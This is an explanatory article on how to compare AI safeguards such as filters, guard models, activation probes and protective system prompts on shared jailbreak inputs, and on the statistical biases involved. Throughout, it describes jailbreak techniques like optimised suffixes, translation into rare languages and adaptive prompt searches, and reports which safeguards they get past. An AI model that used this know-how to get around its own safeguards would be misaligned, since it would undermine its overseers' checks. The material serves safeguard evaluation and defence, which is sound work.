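# Controlling for confounding when AI safeguards are compared on the same adversarial inputs

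## What sharing the inputs controls for and what it does not

An AI safeguard is a component that blocks, rewrites or discourages harmful use of an AI system. An input filter rejects suspicious prompts before the model sees them. A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts or replies against a safety policy. A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. A protective system prompt is a set of instructions the developer puts before the user's text. Developers often run several safeguards around one protected model, called the target model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around each of two small open-weight models.

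Evaluators test safeguards with adversarial inputs, which are prompts written or optimised to draw out harmful content despite the safeguard. An attack that gets past the safeguard counts as a breach if a grader, either a person or another model, judges it successful. For a classifier scored without a model behind it, a breach is a harmful input it fails to flag. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that end in a breach.

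A low ASR may have nothing to do with the safeguard, because target models refuse many harmful requests on their own. Evaluators therefore also run an undefended arm, in which the same inputs go to the same target model with no added safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent plain harmful requests to the model Vicuna-7B behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, 7% ended in a breach. The rate was also 7% in the undefended arm, so the low rate with the filter is not evidence that the filter protected the model.

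People who compare two safeguards usually want to know either which one lets fewer attacks through or whether both fail on the same inputs. The first question is about a difference between two rates, and the second is about an association between two yes/no outcomes. The rates do not determine the association. If A and B each let through 20 of the same 100 attacks, anywhere from 0 to 20 attacks could get past both, and that number matters a great deal to a developer who plans to stack them. Running both safeguards on the same inputs helps answer both questions, but it removes a bias from only one of the answers.

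### A gap that comes from the attacks

Suppose attacks are either strong (hard for a safeguard to stop) or weak. Safeguards A and B are equally good, each letting through 60% of strong attacks and 10% of weak ones. A red team (people who attack the system to test it) is more curious about A and aims most of its strong attacks at A.

| | Strong attacks | Weak attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
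| Breaches of A | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Breaches of B | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

A appears 30 percentage points worse than B, but the whole gap comes from the mix of attacks. The mix can even reverse a ranking. If A were the better safeguard and let through only 50% of strong attacks and 5% of weak ones, it would still have 41 breaches to B's 20.

Attack strength is a confounder here, a common cause of the two things under comparison:

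    safeguard the attack meets  ←  attack strength  →  breach

Strength influenced where the red team sent each attack, and it influenced whether the attack worked. The two ends of the diagram are therefore associated even though swapping A for B would change nothing. (Statisticians do not agree on one definition of the word. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares six formal versions and works out which imply which. For comparing safeguards the common-cause version will do.)

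This mistake is easy to make with published figures. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Researchers had drawn these from larger sets to save computing, drop poor prompts or concentrate on harder ones, often with little record of how they chose. Anyone who compares rates from two such evaluations may lack the information in the first two columns of the table above.

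Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a gap of this kind. One of their safeguards, a perturbation aggregator, sends the target several copies of a prompt with some characters swapped, sorts the replies into refusals and answers, and returns one from the majority. When the attacker searched for prompts separately with and without the aggregator, attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 50% of the time with it and 15% without any safeguard, so the aggregator appeared to make attacks much easier. On identical prompts, this 35-point gap shrank to 11 points or 2, depending on which prompts were used. Prompts from the search against the aggregator succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it, while prompts from the undefended search succeeded 17% and 15% of the time. Even the 11-point gap could be due to chance, since 23 requests ended in a breach only with the aggregator and 12 only without it. On Vicuna-7B,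 the separate searches also made the aggregator look worse than it was. Its advantage over no safeguard was 9 points with separate searches and 14 or 22 points on identical prompts.

### Why one shared set removes this bias

In a fully crossed design every input meets every safeguard. Write $a_i = 1$ if input $i$ breaches A and $0$ if it does not, and $b_i$ likewise for B. Over $n$ inputs the gap in ASR is

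$$\text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i).$$

Each term compares the outcomes of a single input under the two safeguards, so anything fixed about that input, such as its strength, topic, language or length, is the same on both sides of the minus sign. The diagram no longer has an arrow from attack strength to the safeguard, because every attack is run against both safeguards. Strength still affects breaches, but it is no longer a common cause. This holds even if evaluators do not measure strength or know that it varies.

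Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing two ASRs to a clinical trial that compares survival under two treatments. Each patient in such a trial gets only one treatment, so randomising removes the same arrow but balances the two groups only on average. The same prompt can go to both safeguards, so the balance is exact, provided the first run does not affect the second. In practice, this means using a fresh session for each run.

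The size of the gap still depends on the mix of inputs. If a third safeguard, C, lets through 30% of strong attacks and 10% of weak ones, it has 24 fewer breaches than A on a shared set of 80 strong and 20 weak attacks, but 6 fewer on a set of 20 strong and 80 weak. Both comparisons are fair, but they describe different populations of attacks.

Sharing inputs controls only for the inputs. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attack methods, not safeguards, on the same 50 harmful requests, and the result depended heavily on the grader. Attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic ranked first, with a mean attack success rate of 96.0%, when the grader only looked for refusal phrases. They ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Two safeguards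 tested on identical attacks would be just as hard to compare if the graders or the numbers of attempts differed.

### Why failures still coincide

Now suppose A and B receive the same 200 attacks, 100 strong and 100 weak. As before, each safeguard lets through 60% of the strong attacks and 10% of the weak ones. Assume also that, among attacks of equal strength, success against A is independent of success against B. The expected counts are as follows.

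| | Past both | Past A only | Past B only | Past neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Weak | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 37 | 33 | 33 | 97 |

The comparison correctly shows no difference between the safeguards, with 70 breaches each. The association between their failures looks alarming, though. If the failures were independent, about 24.5 attacks would get past both safeguards (35% of 35% of 200), but the table shows 37. Of the 70 attacks that beat A, 53% also beat B, compared with only 25% of the 130 that A stopped.

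Only the attacks connect the two safeguards. An attack that has beaten A is probably strong (60 of the 70 that beat A are), and strong attacks tend to beat B as well. Attack strength is again a common cause, but this time it affects whether A is breached and whether B is breached, and the crossed design removes neither effect. If anything, sharing the inputs creates this link between the breaches, because both safeguards face an attack of the same strength every time.

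The general result is forty years old and comes from software engineering, where several teams would write the same program separately in the hope that their bugs would fall on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined $\theta(x)$ as the probability that a program, picked at random from all those that programmers might write, fails on input $x$. For two programs picked independently,

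$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence, and the second is the excess. Their illustration uses two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. In the table of 200 attacks, $\theta$ is 0.6 or 0.1 and its variance is 0.0625. Multiplying that by 200 gives 12.5, the difference between 24.5 and 37.

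Failures are therefore independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Even rare failures can be dependent, because dependence comes from how much difficulty varies, not how high it is. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring failures below one in a billion if each program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Assuming a plausible-looking spread of difficulty, they found it would need seventeen, compared with five if failures were independent.

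In experiments, separately built programs have tended to fail on the same inputs. In the best-known experiment, reviewed by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on 1,000,000 test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with versions written by AI agents and also rejected independence. Some groups of versions failed on the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different programming languages. Varying input difficulty may not fully explain either result, because programmers can also share bad habits, and coding agents perhaps even more so.

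The best evidence on safeguards comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who optimised attacks separately against each safeguard and measured whether safeguards failed on the same harmful requests. They used the correlation $\phi$, which is 0 when two yes/no outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of safeguards on Vicuna-7B had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, excluding the guard model, which stopped nearly everything. Two independent runs of the same attack on the undefended model correlated at 0.62. Adjusting for how readily each request breached the undefended model reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced it only from 0.285 to 0.187, so how much of the correlation is explained by request difficulty seems to depend on the target model.

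The theorem assumes that the same inputs are difficult for both components, which need not be true of safeguards. The filter for improbable-looking text blocked all 100 prompts with a machine-made suffix and none of 100 fluent ones, so fluent prompts are the strong attacks against that filter. When two safeguards have different difficulty functions, the excess is the covariance of those functions rather than a variance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that this covariance cannot be negative if both functions rise with one underlying difficulty. Otherwise, it can be negative. For example, if B let through 10% of the attacks that are strong against A and 60% of those that are weak against A, only 12 of the 200 would get past both.

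Whether the excess counts as a bias depends on what one wants to know. The 37 is the right figure for a developer who will face this same mix of attacks and wants to know how many get past both A and B. It is not evidence that A and B share a flaw, because difficulty alone produced the excess. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes such a flaw in two checks on a satellite catalogue, which imported the same table of constants, so no input could make them disagree about a status code. To distinguish a shared flaw from the effect of difficulty, one has to compare outcomes among inputs of similar difficulty.

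### Variables to leave alone

The two usual ways to control for a variable are stratifying and matching. Stratifying means sorting the inputs into groups by that variable and comparing the safeguards within each group. Matching means pairing each observation under one safeguard with an observation under the other that has the same or a similar value of the variable. Giving both safeguards the identical input is the closest match possible. Both methods improve the comparison when the variable is a confounder, but they can make it worse when it is not.

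A mediator is a variable through which a safeguard has its effect. A protective system prompt works largely by making the target open its reply with a refusal:

    protective prompt  →  reply opens with a refusal  →  breach

If an evaluator grouped the results by whether the reply opened with a refusal and then compared the protected and unprotected models within each group, each comparison would include only replies of the same kind. This would hide most of the prompt's benefit, even though the prompt had worked.

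A collider is a variable with two or more causes in the diagram. Suppose a security team keeps a log of every attack that got past at least one of two safeguards:

    attack gets past A  →  attack enters the log  ←  attack gets past B

The log contains only attacks that got past at least one of A and B, so an analyst who studies only the log has conditioned on a collider. Any logged attack that A stopped must have got past B, so each safeguard seems to stop what the other misses, even if their failures are unrelated. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the original medical example, known as Berkson's paradox. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, then among hospital patients, having one disease makes the other less likely.

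*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) states the textbook rule that an analysis should control for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. Applying the rule requires knowing how the data came about, because grouping by a confounder and grouping by a collider can both change an association, and an evaluator can't tell from the numbers alone which change was the correction. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that algorithms that infer a causal diagram from data also rest on assumptions. An evaluator who finds a "difficulty" column in a results file therefore needs to know how it was computed before deciding whether to group by it.

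## Stating the question and choosing the inputs

If a safeguard lets through 12 of 100 attacks, its attack success rate (ASR) on those attacks is exactly 12%, but the developer wants to know how it will perform on future attacks. The estimand is the exact quantity a comparison should estimate, including the population of inputs it refers to. The measured ASR is only an estimate of that quantity.

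Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts. A success criterion $s$ fixes which replies count as harmful. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ fixes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. A set of conditions fixes what the attacker knows and may do, including the number of attempts. The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under those conditions:

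$$\alpha = P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(\text{reply to the attack on request } x) = 1\,\big].$$

Evaluators use a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a grader in place of $s$, because they never have either one directly. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two values of $\alpha$ would answer the question. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own $\alpha$. Testing more prompts narrows the confidence interval but does not fix a failure of either condition.

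### When two rates measure the same thing

The clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues found was in a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and samples replies under many settings, had an attack success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which optimises a suffix for the request, had a rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the suffix attack got a single reply. If a request draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to the 7B version of the model 50 times each at a high temperature, which makes replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

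The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose A always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while B fails on every request with probability 5% per attempt. With one attempt per request, A's ASR is 20% and B's is 5%. With 50 attempts, A's is still 20% and B's is 92%. Both comparisons make sense, but a developer who expects persistent attackers should want the one with 50 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attack methods.

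Measurement validity can fail because some of the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the OpenAI policy it was supposed to break, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Letting the harmless prompts through raises a safeguard's attack success rate (ASR), even though it is the correct response.

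It can also fail through the grader. If the grader recognises a share TPR of the real breaches and wrongly reports a share FPR of the harmless replies as breaches, the expected ASR is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success probability of 0.5, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Its TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on one system, which gives an expected ASR of 0.46, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, which gives an expected ASR of 0.60. The same could happen with two safeguards around one target model, since a protective prompt changes how the target writes its replies and may make them easier or harder to grade. Graders also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used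 graders whose scores are based on different definitions.

Several of these things often change at once. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. In the previous release, the gap was 19.8 points for text systems. According to the new release, the smaller gap should not be read as an improvement in safety, because the two releases tested different systems and used different starting prompts, attacks and graders.

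An evaluator can avoid much of this by writing out the estimand before running anything. For example, it could be "the difference between A and B in the share of requests on this list for which an attacker who cannot see the safeguard's verdicts gets usable instructions from this target model in at least one of ten attempts". Each phrase rules out some other comparison that could be given the same name.

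### Three meanings of "both fail"

Co-failure, in which two safeguards are both breached, needs the same care. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that the term covers three different estimands, and they measured all three in one experiment.

Their seven safeguards were:

- the filter for improbable-looking text
- a statistic that looks for odd tokens without using any model
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompt and reply
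- two probes, one reading a middle layer of the target and one an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- the perturbation aggregator

The harmful requests were the 100 "behaviours" in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Every adjustable threshold was set so that the safeguard blocked 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna-7B as the main target because it refuses relatively little, and nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together if one of them never fails. They then repeated the experiment on the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. For each safeguard and each request, an automated search that took the safeguard into account evolved a population of prompts and kept the best one. They ran every search three times with different random seeds, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. The searches against safeguards had a head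 start because they began with the prompts that the undefended search had found. This probably explains why the system prompt appears to make attacks slightly more successful, with an ASR of 75% against 74% in the undefended arm.

Let $b_A(x) = 1$ if prompt $x$ breaches safeguard A, and let $x_i^A$ be the prompt that a search against A finds for request $i$. The three estimands count different events.

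| Estimand | What counts as a joint breach | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks | $b_A(x_i^A) = 1$ and $b_B(x_i^B) = 1$ | Can an attacker who retargets get the same request past each safeguard? |
| Shared prompt | $b_A(x) = 1$ and $b_B(x) = 1$ | Does one prompt get past both? |
| Assembled stack | $b_{AB}(x_i^{AB}) = 1$ | How often does an attack on the whole pipeline succeed? |

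Two safeguards can often both fail on the same request when each is attacked with its own prompt, but rarely when both receive the same prompt. Suppose a filter blocks odd-looking text and a guard model blocks openly harmful text. An attacker might get every request past the filter with fluent prompts and past the guard model with garbled ones. Under these separate attacks, both safeguards fail on 100% of requests. But if the guard model catches all the fluent prompts and the filter catches all the garbled ones, no prompt in the experiment gets past both.

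In the Vicuna-7B experiment, by contrast, breaches of the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 0.58 when each safeguard was attacked separately. For the shared-prompt estimand, Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled the final prompts of all eight searches (seven against safeguards and one against the undefended model) and gave all 800 to every safeguard. The correlation rose to 1 because neither of these two safeguards blocked any prompts, so the user got the target model's own reply with either one. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended arm. Without that arm, the correlation between the safeguards would have looked like a perfectly shared weakness rather than the result of two safeguards that blocked nothing.

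### Attacking the assembled stack

Developers would like to predict how a stack of safeguards performs from tests of its individual members, which require fewer resources. The obvious method is to count the requests on which every member failed when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this count with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stack. Their results for Vicuna-7B are below.

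| Stack | Intersection of single-member runs | Assembled stack | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six members, no guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Improbable-text filter + odd-token statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Middle-layer probe + early-layer probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe + system prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Odd-token statistic + perturbation aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

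Predictions from the intersection were too optimistic every time. The six-member stack fell short by 12, 9 and 9 points in the three runs, and more than half of its predicted improvement over the best single member did not occur. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. With the guard model included, the intersection and the assembled stack both came to about 2%, which is too close to zero to compare. On Llama-2, the six-member stack let through 6.3%, against a predicted 1.3%.

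Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gap down to interactions between the members. Their own figures suggest that much of it has a duller cause, which is that the search involves luck. For any two yes/no outcomes with rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and correlation $\phi$,

$$P(\text{both}) = p_A p_B + \phi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Two independent searches against the undefended Vicuna-7B each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Both therefore succeeded on about $0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.67$ of requests, which is the intersection in the table for the two probes. Neither probe blocked any prompt that a search had optimised against it. An attacker facing the two probes together needs only one search to succeed, and gets roughly the undefended success rate. The intersection counts a request only if two searches both succeed on it, or all six for the six-member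 stack. The table is therefore good evidence that single-member runs make a stack look safer than it is, but weak evidence that combining safeguards creates new vulnerabilities.

The evidence for interaction is better on harmless prompts, where no search takes place. Tested separately, the seven members refused 60 of 100 such prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused by itself, and the gap was the same in all three runs.

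### When attackers adapt

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing models on a fixed, shared set of adversarial inputs. If evaluators instead search for new attacks against each model, the computing budgets may differ, and small changes in the set-up can shift the success rate a lot.

A fixed set of adversarial inputs only shows how a safeguard handles existing attacks. Real attackers watch what gets blocked and change their prompts, so the safeguard influences which attacks it faces. A set written beforehand cannot include that influence. A safeguard can therefore have a low attack success rate on the fixed set and a high one against an attacker who keeps trying, and the ranking of two safeguards may reverse when they face such an attacker.

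Safeguards tested on the same prompts may also differ in how many of those prompts they saw in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten guard models the same 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Every guard did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That may well be right, but the new prompts were also of a different kind, many of them posing as business or research requests, so some of the drop could be because they were harder. In either case, the overall ranking mostly reflects accuracy on the public prompts, which made up nine tenths of the total.

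When the attacker adapts to each safeguard, the result depends on which attacker is used. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Vicuna-7B with a second kind of search, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 19% against the guard model, just below the 22% with no safeguard, and fell from 75% to 7% against the refusal-encouraging system prompt, which reversed the ranking of the two safeguards. The second search tried about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main one. This smaller budget could explain why most safeguards did better against the second search, but not why the guard model did worse.

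The pooled set of 800 prompts is a reasonable compromise, because every safeguard is tested on the same prompts, including some optimised against that safeguard and some optimised against the others. The pooled rates depend on how many prompts come from each search, but this hardly mattered on Vicuna-7B. With the guard model excluded, the choice of safeguard accounted for 66.7% of the variation in breach rates, and the search that produced the prompts accounted for 8.5%. The search would probably matter more with safeguards that alter the target's replies more often, since four of the seven left the reply unchanged on nearly all the prompts.

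### Keeping the prompts that worked

Evaluators often want a harder test set, and the easy way to get one is to keep only the prompts that have already breached some system. If that system is one of the safeguards being compared, the comparison is biased against it.

Suppose an evaluator compares two safeguards, A and B, on 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts are strong and breach each safeguard with probability 0.5, and half are weak and breach each with probability 0.1. All runs are independent. The safeguards are equally good, each with an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. The evaluator runs every prompt once against each safeguard and keeps those that breached A, on average 300 prompts.

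| | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Breaches of A, selecting run | 250 | 50 | 300 (100%) |
| Breaches of B, selecting run | 125 | 5 | 130 (43%) |
| Breaches of A, fresh run | 125 | 5 | 130 (43%) |
| Breaches of B, fresh run | 125 | 5 | 130 (43%) |

On the selecting run, A looks 57 points worse than B only because the evaluator discarded every prompt that A had stopped. The gap disappears on a fresh run because many of the kept prompts had breached A partly by luck, which does not repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean. A's breach rate falls to 43% rather than 30% because the kept prompts are harder on average. Of these prompts, 83% are strong, compared with half of the original set.

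In this example the extra difficulty doesn't bias the comparison, because the same prompts are strong against both safeguards. Now suppose that 500 prompts breach A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, while the rest breach A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. The safeguards are still equally good overall. The 300 prompts that breach A consist of 250 from the first group and 50 from the second. On a fresh run, 43% of them again breach A, but only 17% breach B. Rerunning them won't close that gap, because the evaluator has selected prompts that A is bad at.

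A rerun is also useless if A is deterministic. A classifier with a fixed threshold returns the same verdict on the same prompt every time. "Half of the strong prompts breach A" then means that A always misses the same half, so all 300 prompts breach it again in the rerun. A's score stays at 100% and B's at 43%. The evaluator needs either new prompts from the same source, on which both safeguards would score about 30%, or a way of choosing prompts that doesn't depend on A's verdicts.

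Language models are often close to deterministic too, because evaluators set them to pick the most likely next word. When Alotaibi and Ahmed re-ran 700 prompts under such a setting, only 6.3% of the replies changed, so reruns like these leave most of the selection effect in place.

Outside AI safety, researchers have studied this kind of selection with test sets for language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four such sets by removing the questions that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 different filtering models. Stronger filtering models left harder questions. On one set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built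 on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because strong filtering on two of the sets left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough together that a few questions can change a rank.

The filtered sets also contained more questions that human annotators disagreed on. A collection of recorded breaches could have a similar fault, because it would include any harmless replies that the grader mistook for breaches.

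*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the related point that a system's score on a test set consisting of its own failures does not measure its ability, as with A's 100% above. Whether such a set can rank other systems is a separate question.

One remedy is to use systems outside the comparison to choose the prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks on four small open models, kept the prompts that succeeded against the most models, and tested ten other models on those prompts. The average ASR was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for randomly chosen prompts. No tested model had helped to pick the prompts, so none was penalized as A was. However, the harder set distinguished less well between models. The share of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals fell from 86.7% to 71.1%, perhaps because many models were now failing on most prompts. The finding about related models also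 applies here, since a guard model that shares its base with one of the selecting systems may do worse than its competitors for that reason alone.

### Keeping the prompts that every guard had caught

Selection can also run in the opposite direction. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five guard models withstand adversarial text added to harmful inputs, using only inputs that all five had flagged before the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore the share of these inputs that a guard passes as safe after the attack. WildGuard had the lowest average ASR across domains, at 19.8%, and Granite Guardian (5B) had the highest, at 92.8%.

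The filter treats the five guards alike and suits measuring how often an attack makes a guard miss an input it would otherwise catch. But it leaves an unusual set of harmful inputs, those recognisable enough for all five guards to catch. The figures for the benchmark's legal domain show how much this matters.

| Guard model | Misses without any attack, all harmful inputs | Misses after attack, inputs all five had flagged |
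|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 36.2% | 3.8% |
| LLM Guard | 44.3% | 38.8% |
| MDJudge 2 | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 49.3% | 86.3% |

Three of the guards have a lower miss rate under attack than without one because the two rates were measured on different inputs. Aegis Defensive flagged only 36.2% of the harmful legal inputs, so if the subset that all five guards flagged came from the same pool, it can contain at most that share of them. Adding a weaker sixth guard would shrink the subset further and could change the other five guards' scores.

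WildGuard's 3.8% is far below the chance that a harmful legal input gets through under attack. If the 3.8% rate held for all the harmful legal inputs WildGuard normally catches, and everything it normally misses stayed missed, that chance would be $36.2\% + 0.038 \times 63.8\%$, or about 39%. Doing the same calculation for the other guards does not change the order of the five in this domain, so here the filter distorts the rates more than the ranking.

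Regression to the mean can also inflate these attack success rates if a guard's verdicts vary between runs. In the example of 1,000 prompts, A stops 700, of which 250 are strong and 450 weak. If an evaluator keeps those 700 and applies an "attack" that does nothing, a fresh run will produce $125 + 45 = 170$ breaches, an apparent success rate of 24%. Running the kept inputs again without the attack would measure this effect, which is zero for a deterministic guard.

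### Keeping the prompts that beat the undefended model

A third kind of filter keeps only the prompts that breach the target model when no safeguard is present. This choice is easy to justify because these are the attacks safeguards are meant to stop. It also means that safeguards get no credit for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

The credit a safeguard gets for blocking prompts that would have failed anyway can be large. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 pooled prompts and the odd-token statistic blocked 295, so a count of blocked prompts favours the probe. But the probe's breaches correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended arm, compared with 0.520 for the statistic. Most of the prompts the probe blocked would have failed without it, whereas the statistic blocked prompts that would have succeeded.

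The filter also has drawbacks. It removes every prompt that fails against the undefended target but works once a safeguard is added, so the remaining prompts cannot be used to detect harm from a safeguard, which the perturbation aggregator may have caused on Llama-2. The filtered set is also specific to one target model. The main search breached the undefended Llama-2 far less often than the undefended Vicuna-7B, so the same filter leaves a much smaller and different set for Llama-2.

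Reusing saved replies can also bias the comparison. Suppose the undefended model has the same breach probabilities as A in the example, and the evaluator keeps the 300 prompts that breached it. An input filter that never blocks a prompt leaves the target's saved replies unchanged, so it gets an ASR of 100%. A protective prompt that has no effect still requires the target to write new replies, and it scores 43%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the protective prompt stops more than half of the attacks. To avoid this, the evaluator can select prompts using one undefended run and then generate fresh replies for every arm, including a second undefended one. Both safeguards would then score 43%, the same as the model with no safeguard.

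## Keeping everything except the safeguard the same

Tests of different safeguards on the same inputs can still differ in thresholds, grading, model versions and the attacker's effort, so the evaluator has to remove each of these differences separately or measure how much it matters.

### Telling strict safeguards from good ones

Most classifiers score a prompt and block it if the score passes a threshold. The threshold sets the safeguard's operating point, which evaluators usually describe by the share of harmless inputs the safeguard blocks. Any classifier can reach an ASR of zero with a threshold that blocks everything, so an ASR means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that get no answer.

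Suppose safeguard A stops 90% of attacks and blocks 10% of harmless prompts, while B stops 80% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless prompts. A's ASR is half of B's. But if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, loosening A until it blocks only 1% of harmless prompts cuts the share of attacks it stops to 59%. B therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts better, and A had the lower ASR only because it was stricter.

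*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 moderation systems and jailbreak detectors from 17 developers on the same inputs, and reports detection rates alongside false-positive rates, speed and cost. On ordinary harmful content, the best specialised classifiers and the best general-purpose language models both caught 93% to 96%, with similarly low false-positive rates. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and also the lower median false-positive rate. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so strictness alone cannot explain why the general-purpose models did better on both. The content-moderation test excluded borderline content, so its false-positive rates come from easy cases. A developer whose users ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects should expect more false refusals.

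The choice of harmless prompts can matter as much as the choice of safeguard. For example, in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) set each threshold on the same 100 harmless prompts that they later used to measure false refusals. With 100 prompts, a 1% target allows only one false block. The researchers then repeated the experiment with thresholds set on 805 other instructions.

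| Safeguard | ASR, thresholds from the 100 test prompts | ASR, thresholds from 805 other instructions | False refusals, first thresholds | False refusals, second thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-token statistic | 35% | 64% | 9% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 60% | 66% | 9% | 15% |
| Improbable-text filter | 66% | 67% | 8% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 68% | 70% | 8% | 26% |

With the first thresholds, the odd-token statistic (called a token-anomaly filter in the study) looks far better than the improbable-text filter. With the second, its lead falls from 31 points to 3. Alotaibi and colleagues also reran the attack searches, so changes of a few points may be due to chance, but a rise of 29 points is much larger than any other in the table. This rise was barely visible in the false refusal rates. The target alone refuses 8 of the 100 harmless prompts, so the statistic appeared to add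 only one refusal with the first thresholds and none with the second.

Giving every safeguard the same target false-positive rate does not fully solve the problem either. Both probes in the second experiment had a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but on the benchmark's harmless prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% and the early-layer probe 7%. Those prompts were written as harmless counterparts to the harmful ones, so they lie closer to the threshold than ordinary instructions do. An evaluator should set thresholds on harmless prompts that resemble what users will send, keep those prompts out of the test set, and report each safeguard's false-positive rate in the test.

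Safeguards without a threshold also differ in strictness. In the later version of the study, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the refusal-encouraging system prompt raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 39%. The guard model and the middle-layer probe happened to have the same false refusal rate, 26%, so their ASRs can be compared fairly directly. Under the main attack, the guard model's ASR was 3% and the probe's was 73%. The guard model refused more of a second set of harmless prompts than the probe did, 35% against 25%, but that difference is small compared with the 70-point gap in ASR.

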